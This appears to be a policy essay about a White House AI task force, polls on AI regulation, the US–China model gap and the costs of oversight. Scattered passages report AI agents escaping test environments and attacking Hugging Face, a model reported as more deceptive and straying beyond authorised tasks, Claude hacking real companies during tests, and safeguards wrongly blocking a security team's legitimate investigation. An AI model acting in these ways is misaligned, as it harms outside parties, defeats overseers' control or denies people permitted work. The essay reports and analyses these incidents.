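The task force can persuade AI companies but can't compel them. Commentators disagree about whether that is a flaw, largely because some worry about slowing down and want the group to keep the government out of the industry's way, while others worry about unchecked risk and want binding rules.

### From "hoax" to "huge challenge" at RedState

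On October 16, the day after the task force's first full meeting, the conservative news and opinion site RedState published *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (Christoph, 2026). The headline describes that challenge as "Rein in AI Without Kneecapping US Advantage".

Success on these terms means reining in AI without kneecapping the industry. The headline is weak evidence that Christoph fears lost speed most, because "kneecapping" is a harsher term than "reining in", but editors often write headlines. The test closely resembles what Kupor had told CNBC four days earlier, and it is just as hard to apply without knowing how much lost advantage would count as kneecapping. A two-week delay to one model would hardly cripple the industry, but a year's ban on training new models might.

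A month earlier, two other RedState writers had taken a very different line on whether AI needs reining in at all. Sellers (2026), in *A Few Stray 'Terminators' Are Worth Blocking Leftists*, was willing to accept a few rogue machines to keep the left from monopolising information. Two days later, Clark (2026), in *Trump Unveils ‘AI Force,’ Rightly Slams 'Radical Left Dumocrat' Hoaxes*, sided with Trump against people who fear superintelligence.

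Anthropic's disclosure about the visa forms and the task force's angry reply both came between those articles and Christoph's. Once Trump's appointees had accused an AI company of "fraudulent use" of government systems, it was harder for his supporters to call the subject a hoax. That may explain the change in tone, though the three writers, all at one site, may simply disagree.

Laffin (2026), another conservative, was gloomier, arguing in the Washington Examiner article *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to* that regulating AI takes a shared morality that the country no longer has. Laffin thinks the realistic path is to beat China and "pray that catastrophes are small". Laffin takes the danger more seriously than Clark does, but seems to think losing to China is the only outcome that policy can still prevent. Sam Altman has said something similar more cheerfully, telling Politico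 that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits (quoted in Hashim and Irwin).

Laffin's claim about morality is too strong. Americans who disagree about religion and abortion still want planes to land safely, and the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines without settling those arguments. A rule against letting AI agents hack hospitals needs about as much moral agreement as a rule about aircraft maintenance. Laffin's case is stronger on questions such as what a chatbot should tell a teenager about sex. California and New York have already passed laws on frontier models, so Americans can govern AI at least a little, though Laffin's pessimism about Congress is much more justified.

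### Townsend and the founders

Frances Townsend, who was President George W. Bush's homeland security and counterterrorism adviser from 2004 to 2008 (Miller Center, *Frances Townsend Oral History*), is much more hopeful. She sees a chance for the task force "to do two big things at once", one of which is to strengthen national security, in an article RealClearDefense published on December 1. The article's headline and opening appear in RealClearPolitics' *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026).

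Townsend is plainly more worried about losing speed. In an earlier opinion piece with Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, she called the US lead over China "razor-thin" and warned that China had a five-part plan to overcome it, according to The Daily Signal's *Frances Townsend*. For her, success therefore means winning, a word Kupor also used when speaking to Axios.

Anyone with Townsend's priorities still has a good reason to want government inspectors checking the labs' security, because Chinese spies could quickly wipe out much of the US lead by copying an American lab's best model. Tests of models' hacking ability are also worthwhile on these grounds, since the Pentagon can learn from them what a rival could soon do. Concern for national security is a weaker reason to inspect a model for other faults, such as giving patients bad medical advice.

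The choice of chairman suits Townsend's priorities better than it suits some of the group's other duties. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, pointed out that Clayton, the head of American intelligence, would now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Knowledge of China's plans is useful for competing with China, but much less useful for working out how AI will affect workers such as truck drivers.

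Many investors and founders want Washington to do even less. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026), an Associated Press report by Garance Burke, covers San Francisco's Tech Week, which ended on October 11. Burke found venture capitalists and founders there "ebullient" about the White House's stance on regulating AI, which Burke summed up as "don't do it". They fear that regulation would slow them down, and they would consider the task force a success if it produced no new rules.

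The people at Tech Week are a poor guide to what the whole industry thinks, since the heads of several frontier labs had asked for a slower pace only weeks before. They also have money at stake, though that doesn't make them wrong about the cost of rules. A start-up with twelve employees would struggle to pay for a safety audit. But self-policing is also a risk for small companies, because the accord lets the large companies that signed it update safety standards among themselves. A founder who welcomes self-policing today could find in two years that customers expect every supplier to meet standards that only the large companies can afford.

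### Critics who want more power

Stan pointed out that the group lacked legal power and money, and wrote that it had "no place in government". These complaints reflect a larger fear that risks will go unchecked. Stan contrasted the American approach with Europe's, noting that the European Union had ratified the Council of Europe's AI treaty in May. By that comparison, success would involve legal obligations.

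The contrast is fair but slightly oversimplified. The treaty binds governments, gives each of them considerable freedom in how to deal with private companies, and doesn't provide for fines. Europe's power to punish a frontier lab comes from a separate law, the EU's AI Act.

Stan also reported that the FTC's investigation into agents that escaped from test environments covers METR as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. METR is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do without human help, so it is the kind of outside evaluator that the accord relies on. The FTC may have good reasons to question METR, but if testing a dangerous model can lead to a subpoena, some evaluators will refuse to test the most dangerous models, which Kupor's plan needs people to examine.

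David Robinson, who quit OpenAI's safety team in October, wrote in The Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. In the passages Hashim and Irwin quote, Robinson argues that frontier labs should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy" so that one human mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI also fired three employees in October. One of them believed the dismissal was "for prioritizing safety" over the company's near-term interests, though this is only that employee's account.

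Robinson was writing about OpenAI, not the task force, but the comparison with nuclear plants and airlines suggests a demanding test for it. Robinson is clearly more worried about unchecked risk, and by that test the task force would succeed if labs planned slowly and built in backups even when a rival was about to launch. Those industries reached their present standards partly because regulators can shut a reactor or ground a fleet. The task force has no comparable power over a model.

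Democrats in Congress responded to the public alarm with their own plans. In the week after Trump's announcement, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a plan under which officials and outside specialists would keep frontier models under "constant oversight", according to Hashim and Irwin. Cantwell, too, treats unchecked risk as the main concern. A voluntary review of up to 30 days would fall well short of constant oversight, however smoothly the task force ran it.

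Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute responded to Cantwell's plan by saying there would be no national framework unless she got serious about overriding state laws on frontier models. He is probably right that one couldn't pass otherwise, since any law needs some Republican support and many Republicans want a single national standard. But not all Republicans oppose strong powers. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in the same week that he supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue".

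Some lawmakers would reject the task force's purpose. Trump told the group to make sure America leads the world in super intelligence, but Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Vinh Nguyen, who wants an industry-run regulator with outside members, is one of the few commentators to offer the group detailed advice on how to succeed in its current form.

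### Is the government regulating AI or not?

Some of these accounts contradict each other on whether the government plans to regulate AI. RedState's summary says the task force aims to regulate it. KQED's report says the White House has decided not to, and that the country is further from governing AI than it was a few years ago. The Center for American Progress thinks the government already has a de facto licensing system.

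The task force itself can't issue binding rules, so RedState is wrong about it, at least in the usual sense of "regulate". Its report could still lead other agencies to regulate under their own laws.

KQED's claim is right about general federal duties. In 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make developers report on the training and safety testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and no equally binding requirement has replaced it. The claim is wrong if it includes the states, because none had laws on frontier models in 2023 and some have since passed them.

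Officials now do a lot without general rules. In June, the Commerce Department cut off public access to two Anthropic models, which no official did to any chatbot under Biden. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher, who complained to the Associated Press that the government was letting AI companies "do whatever they want". That is a fair description of the rules for most companies, which are few, but the government sometimes uses great force against a single company, as it did with Anthropic.

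### The Reuters/Ipsos poll

Many voters agree with Stewart. Reuters published a poll by the research firm Ipsos on October 7, three days after Trump announced the task force. Among registered voters, 57% said the administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). Among Democrats, 80% supported stricter government regulation, as did 61% of Republicans.

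A Taiwanese news summary, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), adds several figures:

- 62% worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future.
- 56% supported limits on building data centers, including 69% of Democrats, 55% of independents and 43% of Republicans.
- 57% opposed letting the government use AI to choose targets for military strikes, up from 49% in August 2025.
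- A third of Republicans were among those who faulted the administration.

The summary doesn't give the sample size or the exact questions. According to Ipsos (2026), the same partners ran another six-day poll in June, with 4,531 interviews and a margin of error of 1.7 points for registered voters. If the October sample was anywhere near as large, chance can't explain the majorities. The missing wording is a bigger problem, because "stricter regulation" could mean anything from a warning label to a ban.

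The poll also doesn't measure public opinion of the task force, which Trump announced on October 4, when most of the interviewing was over. Ipsos finished on Monday, October 5, so it must have started on September 30, the day after the companies signed the accord. The results are therefore evidence that the accord hadn't reassured people, or that they hadn't heard of it.

Other polls also show demand for more regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, while 12% wanted less. Navigator is a progressive project, but its figure for Republicans, 61%, is the same as the Reuters/Ipsos figure.

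Jobs were voters' greatest worry in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, where 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74% who named competition from foreign workers and 60% who named illegal immigration. None of the task force's committees is named for jobs, so the group could satisfy both Christoph and Townsend and still disappoint most voters.

It is less clear whom voters want in charge. In Navigator's poll, people most trusted independent experts outside government and industry. But 74% of voters in a Harvard/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). These answers are compatible if people want an agency that relies on outside experts. Navigator's result gives some support to Kupor's preference for outside audits, but people may not consider an auditor independent if a lab chooses and pays it.

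The task force has not visibly improved Trump's standing on the issue. In a November Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56% of registered voters disapproved of his handling of AI and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ortutay and Sanders reported 67% disapproval in October, but that figure came from a poll of all adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, so the drop to 56% doesn't show that opinion has softened.

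### What voters would give up

The October results show that voters want stricter rules but don't measure what voters would give up to get them. Many may not see slower progress as a loss. In an earlier Reuters/Ipsos poll, more than half of Americans said that slowing AI development would be good, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly.

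The AP-NORC poll also found that about eight in ten adults considered keeping AI under human control an extremely or very important goal for the government, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. This is nearly the reverse of Townsend's priorities, and it fits poorly with Kupor's "we need to win". But respondents could rate every goal highly, so they didn't have to choose between them.

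In two other polls, voters weighed AI's risks against competition with China, with different results. In December 2025, Fox News found that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to managing AI's risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Three months later, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk. Of these, 43% chose letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, 33% chose strict regulations "that might allow countries like China to become the world leader", and 23% weren't sure.

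Much of that gap probably comes from the wording. Hardly anyone objects to being careful, and Fox's question mentioned no downside to it. Napolitan's question linked the downside to "strict" government rules and offered a "don't know" option. Caution still led by ten points, but it no longer had a majority. A politician could honestly cite the Fox poll as a mandate to slow down, or the Napolitan poll as evidence that the public is divided.

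Even Napolitan's question was vague about the size of the risk. A regulation that "might" let China lead could have a 2% or a 60% chance of doing so, and each voter had to guess the odds. A more useful question would describe a specific tradeoff, such as delaying one model by two months to fix a known fault while a Chinese rival catches up by two months.

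## How large the US lead is and what oversight would cost it

How much a two-month delay matters depends on the size of the American lead, which people measure in several ways. One is the number of months before a Chinese model can do what the best American model does today. Another is computing power, the chips that a country's companies have for training and running models. A third is the share of the world's users who choose American models. Oversight affects each differently. A 30-day review, for example, delays a release but doesn't reduce the number of chips companies have.

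### Months between the best models

The latest official figure for the US lead in AI in general is eight months. In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

CAISI compares the trend in ability scores for leading American models with the trend for Chinese ones. To calculate the scores, it assumes that a model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)) chance of solving a task of difficulty δ, and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the test results. On the scale CAISI publishes, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so if DeepSeek V4 solves a given task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

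CAISI committed to its tests in advance, and some of the questions weren't public, so DeepSeek couldn't easily have trained its model on them. On the tests DeepSeek chose for itself, the model looked only two months behind. But CAISI's result also depends on its choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three math contest problem sets, yet solved an estimated 32% of a set of hard hacking tasks, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5.

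The Decoder, a technology news site, suspects that CAISI has a political agenda. It notes that an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap, while CAISI's showed a widening one. CAISI may be biased, but advertising a big lead is awkward for an administration that resists regulation, because a country eight months ahead has more time to be cautious than one eight weeks ahead.

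Epoch AI's capabilities index uses similar statistics on different tests. By that measure, Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were about four months behind the best closed ones.

The estimates diverged further on July 16, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which produces the parts of a program that users see. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the US lead at a couple of weeks.

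scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, worked out the lag on two indexes. It was 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's, using preliminary results. The second range is more convincing as a measure of general ability, because Epoch AI's method takes account of how hard each test is. scaling01 is a pseudonymous blogger, but the post sets out the calculations in detail.

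Hacking tests also showed a substantial gap. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that slightly older Chinese models were four to seven months behind on such tasks, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

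All these figures measure how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese one is now. For policy, it is more useful to know how long China will need to match the best American model. scaling01 estimated that Chinese labs would need about nine to eleven months from April to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview. This forecast is based on trend lines, so it is less certain than the other figures, but it suggests a much more comfortable lead than the July headlines did.

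Percentages are less helpful, because a 3% gap on a test that every leading model nearly aces could amount to many months of work. Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the top American model led by just 2.7% in March, Business Today (2026) reported. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record. Stanford's figure was lower, so the two probably weren't measuring the same thing.

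Rankings have moved back in America's favour since July. Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's list by mid-September as American companies released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026) estimated in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months. Overall, the US lead in released models seems to be four to nine months. The best American labs also have stronger models that they haven't released.

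### Chips and customers

The American lead in computing power is larger but harder to measure, and neither government seems to publish a count of its country's AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI systems it identified, and China 15%. These shares are rough because those systems were perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world total, and old because the data ended in March 2025.

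More recent reports also suggest that Chinese labs are short of computing power, though they don't give a national total. American export controls and a shortage of capital both hold the labs back, according to Brookings, which notes that Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years. Chinese chipmakers can't supply enough chips to make up for the controls. "Their problem is they can't get the volume," the consultant Paul Triolo said of the labs, as quoted in Egypt Independent. After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked computing power, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*.

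American labs have invested in huge models that need a lot of computing power, while China has concentrated on open models and on spreading AI quickly through its whole economy, according to *Two Loops* (2026) by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China. China could therefore stay months behind at the frontier and still win customers.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, far more than any Chinese developer is likely to have outside China. This is the company's own count, and it leaves out people who run downloaded models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese developers were slightly ahead among open models, with about 17% of downloads over a year compared with about 16% for American developers. Downloads are a poor measure of users, since a company may download one model and serve it to a million people,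 while a hobbyist may download ten and use none of them.

CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in worldwide use of Chinese models. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. If so, releasing expensive closed models faster won't do much to win back the users of Chinese models.

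### What caution cost OpenAI

The best evidence on the price of caution comes from OpenAI, which slowed itself down repeatedly in the second half of 2026.

OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Monitoring alone took extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of that needed to run the monitored models.

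OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During that pause, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Safety chief Saachi Jain said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

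The damage to OpenAI's position doesn't look severe. In mid-November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranked second in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The national lead depends on the best American model from any company, so the country may lose nothing if OpenAI stops for 11 days while Anthropic and Google carry on.

These were company decisions, though, so they are weak evidence of how much a government review would set back US labs. OpenAI's engineers already knew their own systems and could restart work as soon as they were satisfied. Officials would need time to learn how a model works, and they might take longer to approve it because they would be blamed for an accident but wouldn't profit from a launch. On the other hand, OpenAI paused while its American competitors kept going, a disadvantage that a rule for every lab would remove. OpenAI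 also hasn't published a figure for what it lost.

The clearest case of a government-imposed delay is the export-control order on Anthropic in June. Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the order, and Kimi K3 came out 15 days later, according to *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026). Moonshot must have started on a model of Kimi K3's size well before June, so the order probably doesn't explain its release. The order also restricted access to finished models and didn't require Anthropic to stop developing the next one.

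### A 30-day review, step by step

The cost of a review depends heavily on whether research continues while it is under way. A simple example makes this clear, with these assumptions:

- A Chinese rival matches each American model 240 days (about eight months) after the American lab finishes it.
- The lab needs 90 days to develop each new model.
- Every model goes through a 30-day review before release.
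- The review doesn't affect the rival's speed.

If the lab works on the next model during the review, every model comes out 30 days late. The second model is ready on day 90 and comes out on day 120, and the eighth is ready on day 630 and comes out on day 660. The public lead falls from 240 days to 210 and stays there, while the lab's lead in research doesn't shrink.

If the lab can't start the next model until the review is over, the delays add up. The second model comes out 60 days late, the fourth 120 days late, and the eighth 240 days late, on the day the rival catches up.

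| Model | Release with no review | Release if research continues | Release if the next model waits | Rival catches up | Lead if research continues | Lead if the next model waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 240 | 210 days | 210 days |
| 2nd | Day 90 | Day 120 | Day 150 | Day 330 | 210 days | 180 days |
| 4th | Day 270 | Day 300 | Day 390 | Day 510 | 210 days | 120 days |
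| 8th | Day 630 | Day 660 | Day 870 | Day 870 | 210 days | None |

Most real reviews would fall between these cases. If each review lasts *r* days and stops a fraction *f* of the work on the next model, the *n*th model comes out *r* × [1 + (*n* − 1)*f*] days late. With 30-day reviews that stop a tenth of the work, the eighth model comes out 51 days late, which leaves a lead of more than six months.

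If the US lead is only 4.4 months, the low end of scaling01's range on the Epoch AI index, 30-day reviews would erase it by the fifth model if work on each model had to wait for the previous review. If research continued during reviews, about 100 days of the lead would remain. If the lead is about six weeks, as Artificial Analysis's figure suggests, a single 30-day delay would use up most of it. So people who think China has nearly caught up have reason to fear reviews, and the dispute over tests is also about how cautious the US can be without losing its lead.

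Frontier AI models improve only slightly in 30 days. Since late 2024, the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, or a little over one point every 30 days. The uncertainty in a single model's score is often several points.

A 30-day review might not delay a launch by 30 days. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 42 days before the company announced it on April 7, though the February version may not have been the final one. A 30-day review that began in February could have finished without delaying the launch.

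The assumption that research can continue at full speed is less safe, because labs use their newest models to develop the next ones, for example to write the code that makes experiments run quickly on AI chips. The administration's unpublished framework reportedly limits even employees' use of a model under review. This may be the framework's most useful safeguard, but it would also raise *f*. Officials could reduce that increase by letting employees use the model for research under close monitoring.

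The rival's speed probably also depends on American progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue for estimating how the gap would change if American labs slowed down. They separate the progress China makes with its own chips, talent and data from the progress it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, spying and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If a large part comes from distillation, holding back an American model also holds back its imitators, and the rival will need more than 240 days. If most of it is homegrown, the table is about right. Nobody outside the labs seems to know the proportions.

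### How oversight could protect the lead

Oversight is most likely to help the US lead by preventing theft. A rule that made labs guard their models better could slow Chinese competitors down. In the example, a rival working at 90% of its former speed would need about 267 days to catch up instead of 240. The extra 27 days would nearly offset the 30-day review.

Labs already have a commercial reason to stop others from copying their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a joint mechanism against distillation, the White House has issued a memorandum on it, and both houses of Congress are working on bills, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). But a lab has no commercial reason to spend more on security than theft would cost it, even if the theft would also do strategic harm to the country,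 so there is a decent case for government security standards.

It is uncertain how much such standards would help. The Fudan paper argues that distillation is widely accepted in the industry and that Washington is treating ordinary competition as theft. American officials speak of "industrial-scale distillation", and Anthropic says it has traced attempts to Chinese labs, but neither claim shows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from American models. The current reviews also test a model's ability to break into computers and don't cover the lab's own security against break-ins.

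There is better evidence that oversight could save time by preventing accidents. OpenAI's two-week pause and suspended training run followed an escape that stronger isolation might have prevented. It had to rebuild its research systems anyway, under pressure and with work stopped. An inspector who had found the weakness in May could have saved it much of that time. Anthropic's experience suggests that there were problems to find. After the Hugging Face attack, it checked 141,006 past tests and found three in which Claude had hacked a real company, the first in April, according to Cain. Two of the three companies hadn't noticed. The labs' own staff had missed the problems for months, though this doesn't prove that a government inspector would have done better.

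Public trust could protect the US lead by helping companies keep building the data centers that supply computing power. A majority of likely voters already oppose new AI data centers, and a serious accident could turn that opposition into local bans on construction. Visible oversight could plausibly reassure people, but there is no good evidence yet that a review or an audit has made any town more willing to accept a data center.

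### How oversight could erode the lead

As the example shows, delay to research is the greatest danger, and uncertainty about the rules can also cause delay. scaling01 thinks Kimi K3 seemed to catch up in July mainly because American labs were holding back their best models while it was unclear whether they could legally release them. If so, the US lead hadn't shrunk, but customers couldn't buy the best American models. A published review with a fixed deadline would do less harm than an informal request that might come at any time.

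Compliance also takes staff and chips. The best figure available is OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead, but it applies only to running the monitored models, not to all the company's computing, and OpenAI took it on voluntarily. The paperwork seems easier for a large lab to handle. In May, OpenAI published a document explaining how its safety practices correspond to California's law on frontier models and the European Union's code of practice. The document drew on a framework the company already had, while a new lab would have to write its own from scratch.

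Chinese rivals face no such duty. Beijing has required security assessments of public chatbots since 2023, but those focus largely on political content. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has warned that Chinese models can be "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones but come without guardrails, as Stan reported. The joint British and American tests give some support to his claim about guardrails, because Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to write attack code. scaling01 thinks the true American lead could be a month longer than the measured one, because American labs do much more thorough safety testing.

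Competition of this kind pressures companies to lower their safety standards. In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. More recently, OpenAI has argued that a lab should put safety standards before growth in capability if it can't have both, and has asked Congress for mandatory national rules. Those rules would stop American competitors from gaining an advantage by neglecting safety, but they wouldn't bind Moonshot.

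Safeguards can drive customers away too. When Hugging Face's security team tried to investigate the July attack with leading American models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because it looked like hacking. Cain writes that the team instead downloaded GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This is a single incident, and American labs could fix the problem by giving trusted security teams fuller access. But if American models block legitimate work, users may switch to Chinese models even though those are eight months behind.

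### A warning system with China

Much of the case against oversight assumes that China won't slow down, so an agreement with China could weaken that case. The US proposal is modest. Stan reported on October 3 that the administration plans to offer China a warning system for serious AI incidents, so that both governments can act before a problem spreads. Bessent had raised related dangers with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September, including cyber or biological attacks by non-state groups. Only days before the report, Trump had said he didn't want an AI safety deal with China.

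These positions are compatible, since a warning doesn't limit development. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other at once of any accident that risked a nuclear detonation, and both kept building weapons. A similar agreement on AI wouldn't delay releases, so it would barely reduce the US lead. The main risk is that a detailed warning could reveal how an American model works or where a power grid is weak. Officials could limit that risk by sharing the signs of an attack and the steps to stop it, but not the model itself.

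A warning system also wouldn't remove the pressure to release quickly. That would require both countries to accept similar delays. If China also held each finished model for 30 days, the lead between public releases in the example would return to 240 days. If both countries stopped research for 30 days after every 90 days of work, the rival would need about 320 calendar days to complete the 240 days of work needed to catch up. Shared delays like these wouldn't shrink the US lead, but everyone would wait longer for the benefits of better models.

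A mutual pause would be hard to verify. Release dates are public, but an outsider can't easily tell when a lab finished a model or whether its researchers really stopped work. The American government can test Chinese open-weight models without Beijing's permission, but usually only after their release. The two countries could more easily agree to warn each other about incidents, because neither would have to trust the other to pause. Such warnings could also give officials practice in talking to each other before they try anything harder.
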